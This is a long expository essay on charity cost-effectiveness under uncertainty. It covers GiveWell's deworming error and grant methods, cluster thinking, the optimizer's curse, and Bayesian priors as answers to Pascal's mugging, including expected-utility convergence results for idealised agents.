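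The spreadsheet also gave the impairment a severity of 0.463, nearly as bad as blindness, on a scale where death is 1. That figure belonged to a different complication, intestinal blockage, and an official list had swapped the two. The correct severity was 0.024. Together, these mistakes exaggerated the benefit of treating this one symptom by a factor of more than 1,800.

GiveWell's staff became suspicious because the numbers did not fit anything else they knew. If 22 percent of Latin America's 110 million children aged 5 to 14 had such a severe disability, they would lose 11.2 million years of healthy life annually. The official figure for all the effects of roundworm was 31,000 years in that group and 915,000 worldwide. This check is also a calculation, but it uses different data from the estimate it tests.

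The corrected figure still left out the lasting effects of infection, which DCP2 had omitted. Adding them lowered the cost to $138.28, while GiveWell's own best guess for deworming was between $30 and $80. GiveWell's staff also made mistakes. They had noticed only four of the five errors when they first wrote to the spreadsheet's author. In 2013 an outside reader worked through GiveWell's own spreadsheets, found a couple of additional, smaller errors, and described them on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell 2013).

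People who accepted the corrections disagreed about how much the corrections proved. Beckstead said he would previously have been about 97 percent confident that simple mistakes had not thrown off another highly rated DCP2 estimate by a factor of 100. He was now 90 percent confident, which he considered high enough to keep using the report. A GiveWell staff member replied that the deworming figure had been an outlier, and that the most extreme estimates are the most likely to contain extreme errors.

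Crouch was impressed by the investigation but warned against concluding that cost-effectiveness estimates in general deserved less attention. He thought that if experts could improve them so easily, that was a reason to spend more on them. He also thought that GiveWell looked mainly for bad news. Anyone who searches for flaws will find some, so the result is informative only if they find more than they expected. Such a search can also miss reasons why a programme is better than its estimate.

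Karnofsky addressed the last point in November. He wrote that the charities GiveWell investigated already had high estimates, so when its staff looked for problems and found confirmation instead, that counted in the charity's favour. This is a fair answer for the charities GiveWell examined, but it doesn't help an excellent charity whose first estimate was too low to attract interest.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

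Karnofsky later applied the same idea to decisions in general in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A person using sequence thinking builds one model of the problem, makes a best guess at every step and accepts the conclusion. A person using cluster thinking considers the problem from several perspectives, notes which option looks best from each, and gives more weight to the perspectives that seem more robust. Karnofsky called a perspective robust if he would probably still hold it after getting more information or thinking about it longer.

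Cluster thinking limits the influence of any uncertain perspective, however large its numbers. An uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

One of Karnofsky's examples was a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, and one that does research to improve the odds of humans eventually colonising space. He suggested a series of discounts but no starting values. Suppose that space research initially looks a million times better per dollar:

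| | Vaccination | Space research |
|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Doubts about the calculation | × 0.5 | × 0.05 |
| Doubts about the organisation | × 0.5 | × 0.25 |
| Less support from experts | | × 0.2 |
| Weaker record of similar charities | | × 0.05 |
| Adjusted estimate | 0.25 | 125 |

A sequence thinker chooses space research, which is still 500 times better after the discounts. The discounts cut the initial estimate to one 8,000th of its size, but they would reverse the decision only if space research had started out less than 2,000 times better.

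A cluster thinker might score the same facts by how far each can be trusted. Suppose the calculation for vaccination is fairly solid and earns it three points. Vaccination earns two more points each for the better organisation, the experts' support and the record of similar charities. The calculation for space research is so speculative that it earns only one point, so vaccination wins by nine points to one. If space research had started out a trillion times better, the sequence thinker would prefer it by a factor of 500 million, but the cluster thinker's score would still be nine to one. To change the cluster thinker's mind, a supporter of space research would have to make the case more solid, perhaps by winning over experts or by showing how the research would affect the outcome.

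This penalizes large estimates less than the November 2011 model, since a single rough estimate stops counting for more as it grows, rather than counting for less and less. Karnofsky also stressed that cluster thinking does not turn an uncertain probability into a very low one. A cluster thinker can believe that a catastrophe is fairly likely and still give little weight to a calculation about preventing it, if the calculation is shaky enough.

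Karnofsky objected to sequence thinking mainly because one bad number can ruin the whole result. The economist Robin Hanson had defended cryonics with a chain of ten propositions, giving each a probability of 50 to 80 percent. The chance that all ten are true is then between 0.1 and 11 percent. If the right figure for just one of them is 1 in 100,000, that estimate is at least 50,000 times too high. Overlooking an unlikely condition also makes the estimate far too high.

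He noted that successful forecasters usually combine several models and do not let any one of them dominate. If one component of a forecasting system disagreed with the rest by a factor of 10 billion, the designers would look for a coding error. He also imagined a drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value. Lowering the estimate to allow for drunkenness gives little protection, because the same drunk person has to decide how far to lower it, so a firm limit on the influence of strange arguments is safer.

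Karnofsky admitted that limiting the influence of large numbers can look absurd. It might mean giving one charity's better management the same weight as the claim that another's goal is 200 billion times as important. Cluster thinking is also hard to explain and can encourage conformity. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking, which produces original ideas and makes assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them. He used sequence thinking to explore a question and relied on cluster thinking for the final choice.

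By 2014, he thought he had sometimes applied his case against speculative estimates too strictly. He said he had wrongly resisted some arguments because they looked like naive chains of logic, including the case for helping people in poor countries instead of rich ones, and the views of people concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophic risks were most worrying. He had since concluded that supporters of these arguments had researched them much more thoroughly than he had realised.

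Cluster thinking has the same problem with independence as the November model. Experts may favour vaccination because similar charities have a good record, and the charity may look well run because it has been doing familiar work for years. In that case the cluster thinker has counted much of the same evidence three times, so the score of nine to one is too lopsided.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the charity with the highest estimate creates a further problem. Suppose ten charities all have a true value of 10, and an evaluator's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. On average, the highest estimate will be about 14.6, or about 17.5 with a hundred such charities. Even though the evaluator isn't biased about any particular charity, the top one will almost always turn out to be worse than estimated.

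This is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described formally in 2006. When some estimates are rougher than others, the curse also distorts the choice, because the roughest estimates are the most likely to rank first by luck. Smith and Winkler recommended combining each estimate with a prior and ranking the options by the results, the adjustment Karnofsky proposed in 2011. If all the charities have the same prior and equally rough estimates, the adjustment lowers the evaluator's expectations but doesn't change the ranking.

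A former GiveWell analyst who had led its work on cost-effectiveness doubted that this remedy could work for most charitable giving. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he wrote that a sound prior requires records of past estimates and what the programmes then achieved, and that these records seldom exist. He also objected to Karnofsky's claim to be making a Bayesian adjustment by intuition. He argued that anyone who can describe their prior can do the calculation, so someone who can't do it probably has no prior, only ordinary good judgement. But his practical advice was close to Karnofsky's, which was to assess an opportunity with several models and trust it more if it looked good in all of them.

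### How GiveWell chooses grants now

GiveWell has grown from moving about $5 million in 2011 to approving $418 million in 131 grants between February 2025 and January 2026 (GiveWell, 2026). Explicit estimates have also become much more important to it. In September 2011, it expected them to play "a relatively small role" in choosing between its top charities. In guidance updated in September 2026, it calls its cost-effectiveness analyses "the single most important input" into its grant recommendations.

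The DCP2 error helped bring this about. GiveWell (2017) explains, on a page last updated in April 2025, that it relied largely on DCP2's estimates until it found the mistakes. It says it now does its own analysis for every grant it considers, and it publishes the details of those it recommends. Crouch had argued for much the same response, saying that bad estimates called for better ones.

GiveWell compares each programme with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to very poor people, counting only the increase in what they can consume. A programme rated at 10x does ten times as much good per dollar. GiveWell's minimum was 10x in May 2025 and 8x by that November. In 2026 GiveWell lowered it to 6x because it expected to have more money to give away (GiveWell, 2026). A programme rated at 7x would therefore have fallen below the minimum in 2025 but could meet it now, without any change to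 the programme.

GiveWell still follows some of its 2011 approach. It calls its figures "extremely rough" and tells readers not to take them literally. Its analyses are mainly meant to establish whether a programme meets its cost-effectiveness threshold. When two programmes have similar estimates, GiveWell relies heavily on other factors, such as the organisations' track records.

GiveWell also still marks down individual inputs to allow for weak evidence. It cut the effect of deworming by 87 percent, which turns a 10 percent gain in adult income into one of 1.3 percent. It cut the effect of vitamin A supplements by only 26 percent, because it had more confidence in those trials. It also makes a separate reduction for deworming because most children now have far fewer worms than the Kenyan children in the original study. According to GiveWell's *How thin the reed?* (2017), it was at the time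 dividing the Kenyan result by about ten for lighter infections and by about ten again out of caution, which left roughly 1 percent of it.

GiveWell believes that these reductions mostly protect it from the optimizer's curse. Noah Haber, who won a prize in its contest for critics, wanted it to go further and rank programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile of the possible results. GiveWell refused, arguing that this would penalise a programme twice for the same doubts. Its best guess for a bed-net programme in Uganda was 18x, but the 25th percentile was only 7x, so Haber's rule would have put the programme well below a bar of 10x.

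GiveWell acknowledges that reducing a model's inputs can't correct a flawed structure. Its deworming model assumed that the gain in income lasts throughout a person's working life. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* recalculated the benefit assuming it fades over 40 years, and the total fell by 60 percent. GiveWell's staff replied that they had strong prior beliefs about how the effect changes over time and had already applied a conservative discount. But that discount was for doubts about whether the effect is real, and it isn't obvious that it also accounts for how long the effect lasts.

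A second organisation's estimates offer some reassurance. In 2025 Coefficient Giving assessed a set of GiveWell's grants using its own methods, and its figures were on average only 11 percent higher than GiveWell's. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because GiveWell is harsher about weak evidence but includes indirect benefits that Coefficient Giving leaves out. A flaw in a trial that both organisations use would also affect both sets of figures.

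GiveWell still recommends cluster thinking for problems that no model captures, and cites the 2014 post. It asks what experts think of a programme, whether the explanation for the programme's success makes sense, and whether the people running it have done well before. It also consulted decision-makers in finance and philanthropy, none of whom would have relied entirely on a quantitative model.

Its recent decisions about deworming are an example. The case for lasting benefits now rests mainly on one experiment in Kenya, according to GiveWell's *Combination Deworming* (2013), last updated in March 2025. GiveWell used to count two other studies as support. In a study of test scores in Uganda, the effect became statistically indistinguishable from zero when its author added four more years of data. For a study of hookworm in the American South in the early twentieth century, a GiveWell adviser's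 reanalysis found no robust evidence of large benefits. Several follow-ups of the Kenyan children also suggest lasting benefits, but they all depend on the original experiment. *K* in the November 2011 model is therefore now not much more than 1.

GiveWell (2025) has decided to spend less on deworming. Its model assumes that without its grants, infections would be as common as they were before the programmes started. In Kenya they had fallen from 32 percent of those surveyed to 6 percent, so the model probably overstates what further treatment would achieve. GiveWell approved a final year of support there, but kept funding deworming in four Nigerian states without updating its calculation. Its stated reasons were that worms were still fairly common in those states, that the charity Deworm the World had monitored its work well, and that the grant would need little staff time.

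Looking at a programme from several angles can still leave its value uncertain. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reviews about $10 million in grants to help Indian states run their national deworming day. Government figures showed the share of children treated rising from about 55 percent to 80 percent within three years. If the charity caused the whole increase, the grants were worth about 25x. Because treatment might have become more common anyway, GiveWell's best guess was 8x, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 2x to 16x.

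The other evidence was contradictory. Independent surveys of how many children had received treatment often disagreed with the government's figures, sometimes coming out higher and sometimes lower. Researchers supported by the charity found large falls in worm infections, while a government agency found much smaller ones. Indian officials praised the charity, but its staff were in the room at the time. GiveWell concluded that it would make the grants again, but that it should have paid for surveys before the work began and might have learned more by meeting the officials alone.

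## Why the result depends on the assumed prior and error

In Karnofsky's model, the mugger's promise loses value as it grows because of two assumptions. He assumed that the error in an estimate grows as fast as the estimate itself, and that the donor's prior is a bell curve, under which enormous effects are almost impossible. Neither assumption follows from Bayes's rule, and changing either one can change the result.

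### Errors that grow with the claim

Suppose the prior still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the error has a standard deviation of 10 however large the claim. The posterior mean is then *X*/101. This is proportional to *X*, so a mugger can raise it by promising more.

Ord raised this problem in the comments under GiveWell's November 2011 post. He agreed that the error should grow with the estimate but doubted that it should grow so quickly, and he suggested *X*/2 or the square root of *X* instead. The choice matters a great deal for large claims:

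| Claim, *X* | Posterior mean, error of 10 | Error of √*X* | Error of *X*/2 | Error of *X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1.00 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

If the error is halved, the posterior mean still falls eventually, but it starts to fall at a larger *X*. If the error is √*X*, the posterior mean is *X*/(*X* + 1), which rises toward 1 without reaching it. The posterior mean rises without limit if the error grows more slowly than √*X*, and eventually falls if the error grows faster.

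Karnofsky defended setting the error equal to the estimate by considering how likely a rough estimate is to be worthless. Under that assumption, zero is one standard deviation below the estimate, so there is a 16 percent chance that the true value is zero or less, however large the estimate. If the error were instead the square root of the estimate, zero would be one standard deviation below an estimate of 1 but 100 standard deviations below an estimate of 10,000, so the true value would almost certainly be above zero in the second case. Karnofsky allowed that the chance of a worthless estimate might change a little as the estimate rose from 5 to 500, but he saw no obvious way in which it would.

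This is a good defence against the mugger, who offers no more support for a large promise than for a small one. Karnofsky warned that anyone who always gives bigger claims more weight seems bound to pay the mugger. The square-root error is an exception, because the adjusted value keeps rising but stays below 1.

### Claims that are either true or worthless

A bell-shaped error means an estimate can be off by any amount, with small errors more likely than large ones, but the mugger either has magic powers or doesn't. Suppose the true value is the claimed value *E* with probability *p* and zero otherwise. The expected value is then *pE*, so a larger promise is worth more unless *p* falls at least as fast as 1/*E*. To reproduce Karnofsky's result, in which a claim of *E* is worth about 1/*E*, *p* would have to fall as fast as 1/*E*². For example, a claim of a million would need a one-in-a-trillion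 chance of being true.

Steven Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, used cases like this to challenge Karnofsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, paid for the essay, so it came from one side of the dispute. But Kaas began by showing how Karnofsky could be right. He imagined a charity that invents "metawidgets", which have almost a 50 percent chance of being impossible, a 50 percent chance of being worth 1, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of being worth 100. The chance that they are worth 1 adds 0.5 to the expected value, and the chance that they are worth 100 adds 0.01.

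An analyst then reports that metawidgets are worth 100. The analyst's method gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks 0, 1 or 100 at random. This report is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it is 0 or 1. It therefore quadruples the contribution of the extreme possibility relative to the modest one, but the ratio of modest to extreme is still 0.5 to 0.04. The donor should still think mainly about the modest possibility.

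However, if the extreme value is 10,000 instead of 100 and the probabilities stay the same, the ratio becomes 0.5 to 4, and the extreme possibility dominates. A donor who wants to avoid this result has to explain why a value of 10,000 is much less probable than a value of 100.

Kaas applied the same reasoning to Anna Salamon's estimate, from a talk at the Singularity Summit, that research on AI risk saved about eight lives per dollar. He compared it with $1,000 per life for international aid. Even counting only people already alive, a donor would have to put the chance that Salamon's estimate was right below about 1 in 10,000 to favor aid. The comparison does not show that her estimate is credible.

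### Smallpox and the charity doomsday argument

The bell-curve prior has odd consequences even when an estimate is precise. Suppose careful measurement shows that a programme is 10,000 standard deviations better than average, with an error of 1 percent, or 100 standard deviations. The formula reduces the estimate to about 1 standard deviation above average, so the donor dismisses an excellent measurement because the prior made such a large value practically impossible.

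Carl Shulman argued in the comments on the November post that real programmes had already discredited a prior like this. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, only one charity in tens of thousands is more than four standard deviations above the median, and only one in hundreds of billions is more than seven above. A donor with this prior could never accept that one charity was 100 times as good as another that was better than 90 percent of charities, because fraud or a systematic error would always be a more likely explanation.

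Shulman wrote that such a donor could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination or Norman Borlaug's work on high-yielding crops had done much more good than ordinary charity. There would also be little point in GiveWell's research, since donors could do nearly as well by spreading their money across charities, like an index fund. Shulman did not think Karnofsky believed any of this, and took these implications as a reason to reject the model.

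Beckstead offered a partial defence in the comments under Kaas's essay. He suggested that the prior should describe how much good people could reasonably have expected from an action at the time, rather than how much it turned out to do. A share price that rises a hundredfold does not prove that investors had overlooked an obvious bargain. But smallpox is a hard case for this defence, because by the time the global eradication campaign began, doctors had known for more than a century that the vaccine worked.

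Shulman called his second objection the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity survives and settles other star systems, anything that reduced the risk of extinction beforehand will have done an astronomical amount of good. One example is the search for dangerous asteroids, which cost a few million dollars a year for a couple of decades and tracked 90 percent of those as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. But the prior implies that almost no charity can do that much good, so it also implies that humanity will almost certainly die out early, stagnate or remain confined to a small part of space.

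Shulman thought it absurd to reach this conclusion just by reflecting on charities. He imagined living to see the galaxy settled, with radio messages and travellers arriving from other stars. Even then, anyone who held the prior would have to conclude that they had gone mad or that someone was faking the evidence.

Karnofsky did not find the argument compelling. In a comment on Kaas's essay, he replied that extinction may be unlikely. If it is likely, many small actions may together reduce the risk, or the crucial project may get funding anyway. In any of these cases, humanity could have an enormous future even if no single donation today makes an enormous difference.

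Beckstead added that everyday good deeds also affect the distant future, for example by making countries richer or more stable. If the future is vast, ordinary donations are worth more too, and donations to prevent extinction may not be astronomically better. Kaas tried to estimate one of these effects. On very loose assumptions, saving a life in a poor country would bring the settlement of space forward by about 25 milliseconds, which he considered equivalent to reducing the risk of extinction by less than one part in a billion billion. He thought direct work to prevent extinction could easily do better. But his estimate covers only timing, and he admitted that economic growth might also make humanity safer or less safe.

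### What changes with a log-normal prior

Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over the number of lives a donation saves. He had used one to keep the illustration simple, and he thought a log-normal prior was "quite defensible". Under a log-normal prior where one standard deviation is a factor of ten, a charity 100 times as good as the median is only two standard deviations above it. About one charity in 44 does at least that well, so vaccination's effectiveness is no longer puzzling. The argument against astronomical estimates for preventing doomsday still holds, because a charity 10<sup>30</sup> times as good as the median would be 30 standard deviations above it, which has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>197</sup>.

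Ord thought the log-normal distribution's upper tail was still too thin. He thought its lower tail was also wrong, because some programmes do harm and a log-normal variable can never be negative. In the comments under GiveWell's August post, he added that some health programmes save nearly as much money as they cost, so the good they do per net dollar has no upper limit.

A log-normal prior also changes how a donor should calculate an average. Imagine an equal chance of saving 10 lives or 1,000. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100 lives, but the expected number is 505. In general, if the natural logarithm of a quantity has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then

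median = exp(*μ*)

mean = exp(*μ* + *σ*²/2)

A few very large values pull the mean above the median. The mean is 1.65 times the median when *σ* is 1, 14 times when one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and about 40,000 times when one standard deviation is a factor of 100.

In September 2011, a reader, Guy Srinivasan, noticed that Amodei's write-up for GiveWell had confused the two. He redid the calculation with the right formula and found that very uncertain estimates still rarely led to high adjusted values. Karnofsky later said he had tried the same thing and that the results had hardly changed.

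The difference between mean and median matters more for David Barry's figures for a typical charity, which are medians and put a programme costing $100 per life in the top 5 percent. A donor who spread money evenly across all the charities would do better than the median suggests, because the best ones would save a disproportionate share of the lives:

| Range covered by the middle 95 percent of charities | Median cost per life | Cost per life with money spread evenly |
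|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $260 | $220 |
| 100-fold | $670 | $340 |
| 1,000-fold | $1,700 | $390 |
| 10,000-fold | $4,500 | $320 |
| 100-million-fold | $200,000 | $5 |

The first four medians are Barry's, and the other figures follow from his assumptions. From the first row to the fourth, the median cost rises 17-fold while the average changes by less than half. In the last row the typical charity is nearly useless, yet a dollar given at random does on average 20 times as much good as a dollar given to the programme in the top 5 percent, because a tiny number of extraordinary charities do almost all of the good. Two people can therefore agree that the prior is log-normal, and agree on what a top-5-percent charity achieves, but still disagree completely about whether to look for extreme opportunities.

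Barry realised a few days later that he had left out the Bayesian adjustment of the $100 figure itself. Karnofsky thought such calculations distracted from better questions, such as how well a DALY measures the good a charity does.

### Planning for over-optimism

People who know they misjudge small probabilities might try to correct for this in advance. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue to see whether this would help. After losing his wallet, Pascal meets a friend, Arnauld, who warns him that a gang of muggers preys on people who maximise expected value. Pascal decides to plan for the next mugger.

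He supposes there are two equally common kinds of mugger. Given how they look and behave, one kind has a 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> chance of being honest and the other has a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random, so whichever he guesses, the average chance that the mugger is honest is about 1 in 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. Each mugger asks Pascal for his estimate, then promises enough happy days to give him an apparent return of 50 percent on the wallet.

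If Pascal guesses 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> days. That promise is worth about 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> days, which are worth about 7,500 days, so he should plan to accept. Pascal admits it is bizarre that he should turn down muggers who strike him as relatively honest and pay those who seem especially shifty.

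In this model Pascal overestimates by at most a factor of two, so he would still accept the original mugger's offer, which he had valued at 100 happy days in expectation. Arnauld suggests that the bias may be much stronger. People who are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low will overestimate on average, because the high guesses add more than the low ones take away. For example, the average of 1 in 10<sup>14</sup>, 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> and 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> is 3.7 in 10<sup>15</sup>.

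Russell's second model puts both the prior and the errors on a logarithmic scale. Pascal's beliefs about the true probability centre on 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the errors in his estimates have a standard deviation of three. Arnauld calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> by 225, but the log-normal formula implies that he should raise it slightly. After such an estimate, his median belief is about 1 in 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, but a small chance that the true probability is as high as 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> pulls his mean up to about 1 in 4 × 10<sup>11</sup>.

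Either way, the correction is finite, so a large enough promise can overcome it. Russell's muggers make their offers after hearing Pascal's estimate, and his doubts do not grow with the size of the promise. Planning of this kind can change how much they must promise before he gives in, but it can't produce Karnofsky's reversal. Russell thinks such planning is more useful to donors who are honestly trying to compare mosquito nets with something much more speculative, since nobody is raising the stakes to overcome their doubts.

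### How extreme the prior has to be

Kaas's main objection was that Karnofsky needed an extreme prior and had given no good reason to hold one. A smaller objection was that donors might count the same doubts twice. Suppose a careful analyst finds evidence for a value of 10, combines it with a sceptical prior and reports 5. A donor with the same prior who treats the 5 as raw evidence might adjust it again, to 2.5, when the right answer is still 5. Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended making both adjustments. He thought donors should build some doubts into the estimate, such as the share of studies that fail to replicate, and apply others afterwards, such as how unlikely it generally is to find an outstanding charity.

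Kaas noted that under the prior in the 2011 illustrations, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10<sup>22</sup> times less probable than a value at the mean. Karnofsky had justified his scepticism partly by what people learn from their own actions. Kaas doubted that this experience could be extrapolated to global projects, since the effects people see are mostly small, local and over within a lifetime. He wrote that a traveller who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere can expect the first southern one to be white, but shouldn't put the chance of another colour as low as one in a million.

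Karnofsky was also sceptical because many actions had once seemed enormously valuable on a rough calculation, and few had turned out to be. Kaas replied that a few failures are only weak evidence that the estimates were wrong if each project had only a modest chance of success. For example, if five projects each had a 10 percent chance, there was a 59 percent chance that all five would fail.

Kaas also proposed a test of how sceptical people really are. It uses a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has an astronomically large future that people today can protect, and is otherwise fair. Each head doubles the odds of such a future. Kaas expected most people to start changing their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. Forty heads would bring someone who began at one in a trillion to about even odds, but someone who began at 1 in 10<sup>197</sup> would need about 655.

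Karnofsky answered that a low prior probability is not the same as great confidence. If someone says they will pick a whole number at random between 1 and 10<sup>100</sup>, each number has a prior probability of about 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, but a listener immediately believes whichever number they announce. Karnofsky saw nothing wrong with assigning tiny probabilities, since good evidence can quickly overturn them.

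The announcement is strong evidence because the speaker would be very unlikely to name that number unless it had come up. The mugger's claim is much weaker evidence, because a liar could easily say the same thing. So a tiny prior isn't enough to dismiss a charity either. A donor also has to ask how likely it is that the charity would have such a good case if its work were useless.

Karnofsky said that his position was weaker than Kaas had made it sound. He agreed that "Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity" and had meant to rule out only charities that relied on the size of the stakes without a strong case that they could make a difference.

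### Karnofsky's test and a power-law prior

In 2011 Karnofsky proposed a more general test of a prior. He asked whether the probability of having an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. He expected his main conclusions to hold if it does, whatever the prior's exact shape, and expected strange and problematic consequences if it doesn't. He said he had not proved either claim.

Kaas tried a prior that passes the test but has a much heavier tail than a bell curve. He measured charities by lives saved per million dollars and assumed that every charity saves at least 10. He also assumed that the distribution follows a power law, in which the share of charities that save more than *X* is (10/*X*)<sup>1.5</sup>.

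| Lives saved per million dollars | Share of charities | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | All | 30 |
| More than 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| More than 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 |

Kaas supposed that the best aid charities claim to save at least 1,000 lives and that charities working on extinction claim to save at least 100,000. Charities in the higher group are 1,000 times rarer, but each does about 100 times as much good, so the group contributes a tenth as much to the average. Additional evidence favouring the higher group by a factor of ten would make up the difference. If the exponent were closer to 1, weaker evidence would be enough.

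Kaas pointed out that a prior of one in a million is less forbidding than it sounds, because most of the million charities are easy to rule out. One of Kaas's readers gave the example of a donkey sanctuary, which plainly won't save 100,000 lives. A donor also doesn't have to find the exact charity. Someone who narrowed the million down to 100 and picked one at random would expect to save at least 1,000 lives per million dollars. Kaas compared this to meeting an acquaintance in a foreign country, where the odds against it being that person may have been billions to one, but a good look is enough to settle it.

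Karnofsky's expectation also holds under this prior, provided the error still grows with the claim. As GiveWell's November post explained, an estimate with an enormous error is almost equally compatible with every value the donor considers plausible, so it hardly affects their beliefs. After hearing a sufficiently wild claim, the donor would still expect about 30 lives per million dollars, the same average as before. A donor with Kaas's prior can therefore dismiss the mugger and still take a charity with a well-supported case seriously.

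Kaas and Karnofsky also disagreed about what can justify a prior. Karnofsky treated absurd consequences, such as paying the mugger, as a sign that a prior was not sceptical enough. Kaas objected that a probability has to come from some model of the world, not from a preference for the decisions it leads to. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, takes Karnofsky's side. The essay treats it as obvious that a rational person may keep their wallet, and says the most promising way to justify this is extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It acknowledges that such a prior would still permit some long-shot gambles.

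### Sums that do not converge

If the tail of the prior shrinks too slowly, the expected value can be infinite or undefined even without a mugger. Suppose an action has a 1/2 chance of producing 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of producing 4, a 1/8 chance of producing 8, and so on forever. Each possibility contributes 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If every second outcome is bad instead of good, the terms are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and the sum never settles on a value. A power-law prior with an exponent of 1 or less also has an infinite average, even before the donor has seen any evidence.

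Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that under a broad class of priors, an agent with a computable, unbounded utility function (a measure of how good each outcome is) has an undefined expected utility for every action it has not yet tried. The agent does not know how the world will respond to its actions, so it assigns a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has observed so far. The proof requires that these probabilities never fall below some positive computable function of the rule's place in a list of all programs.

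The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs in the list produces in response to the action. De Blanc showed that *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often, much like the "Busy Beaver" numbers in computer science. A computable function limits how fast the agent's probabilities can shrink, so infinitely many rules have a utility whose absolute value is larger than 1 divided by their probability. Each of these rules contributes at least 1 or at most −1 to the sum, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

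An agent like this can't conclude that it should refuse the mugger, because keeping the wallet may have no defined expected utility either. De Blanc concluded that a computable utility function gives convergent results in this setting only if it is bounded, meaning that the utility of every outcome lies within fixed limits.

The theorem does not cover Karnofsky's bell curve, because that prior penalises a hypothesis for the size of the effect it predicts, not just for the length of its description. But the theorem supports part of his test. Anyone who puts no limit on how valuable an outcome can be has to treat huge effects as improbable, or they can't use expected value to guide their choices.

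De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considered other solutions, including ruling out some computable worlds, and suggested that a bounded utility function might be the simplest. Karnofsky rejected a bound. He thought it was worth spending $100 for one chance in *N* of saving *N* lives, however large *N* was, if the calculation was well supported. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on idealised AI agents, examines a related condition, requiring the utility function to be continuous for a best policy to exist. It gives an example in which the agent should act eventually but always does better by waiting one more step.

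### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson suggested a reason that does not rest on experience with charities for assigning huge effects a low prior probability. Very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others. If *N* people depend on one person's choice, someone who knows nothing about their place in the world should put the chance of being that person at roughly 1/*N*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls this a "leverage penalty". It cancels the mugger's advantage exactly, because a promise to save ten times as many people is ten times less likely to be true.

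The mugger can still provide evidence. Suppose he tears open the sky, and the victim thinks this is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is not. The probability that he is telling the truth rises from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*, so paying him is now worth a billion lives in expectation, whatever *N* is. The victim should therefore hand over five dollars while remaining practically certain that it will do no good. Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious", but less foolish than ignoring the hole in the sky.

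The Muggle in "Pascal's Muggle" starts with a probability of one in a googolplex that a mugger can save a googolplex of lives, as he claims (a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is 10<sup>100</sup>). No experience that can fit into a human brain is strong enough evidence to make the claim probable. A few days later, a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. These also imply that humanity's descendants could number a googolplex, which would give people alive today enormous influence, so the Muggle has to reject the equations, however well they fit the data.

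If he saw the hole in the sky, Yudkowsky would suspect that he had set the prior wrongly. Faced with strong evidence for something he had considered a 1-in-10<sup>100</sup> possibility, he would re-examine both the evidence and his reasoning behind the low number instead of mechanically updating it. He had made a similar complaint about Karnofsky's illustrations, in which a precise estimate falls at a value to which the prior gives almost no probability.

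The leverage penalty is also not enough by itself. If the chance of saving *N* people for five dollars is exactly 1/*N*, the offer saves one life in expectation, which is still a bargain. If there is a separate 1/*N* chance for every possible *N*, each adds one expected life and the sum is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses, which should make the sum converge. He called this the best idea he had, but still considered the problem "wide-open".

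Another difficulty, which Kaas pointed out, is that Hanson's argument depends on a disputed theory about how people should reason from their own place in the universe. Someone who gives that theory a 99 percent chance of being right must still allow a 1 percent chance that the penalty does not apply. The mugger's payoff is so large that multiplying it by 1 percent hardly matters, so the mugging works again.

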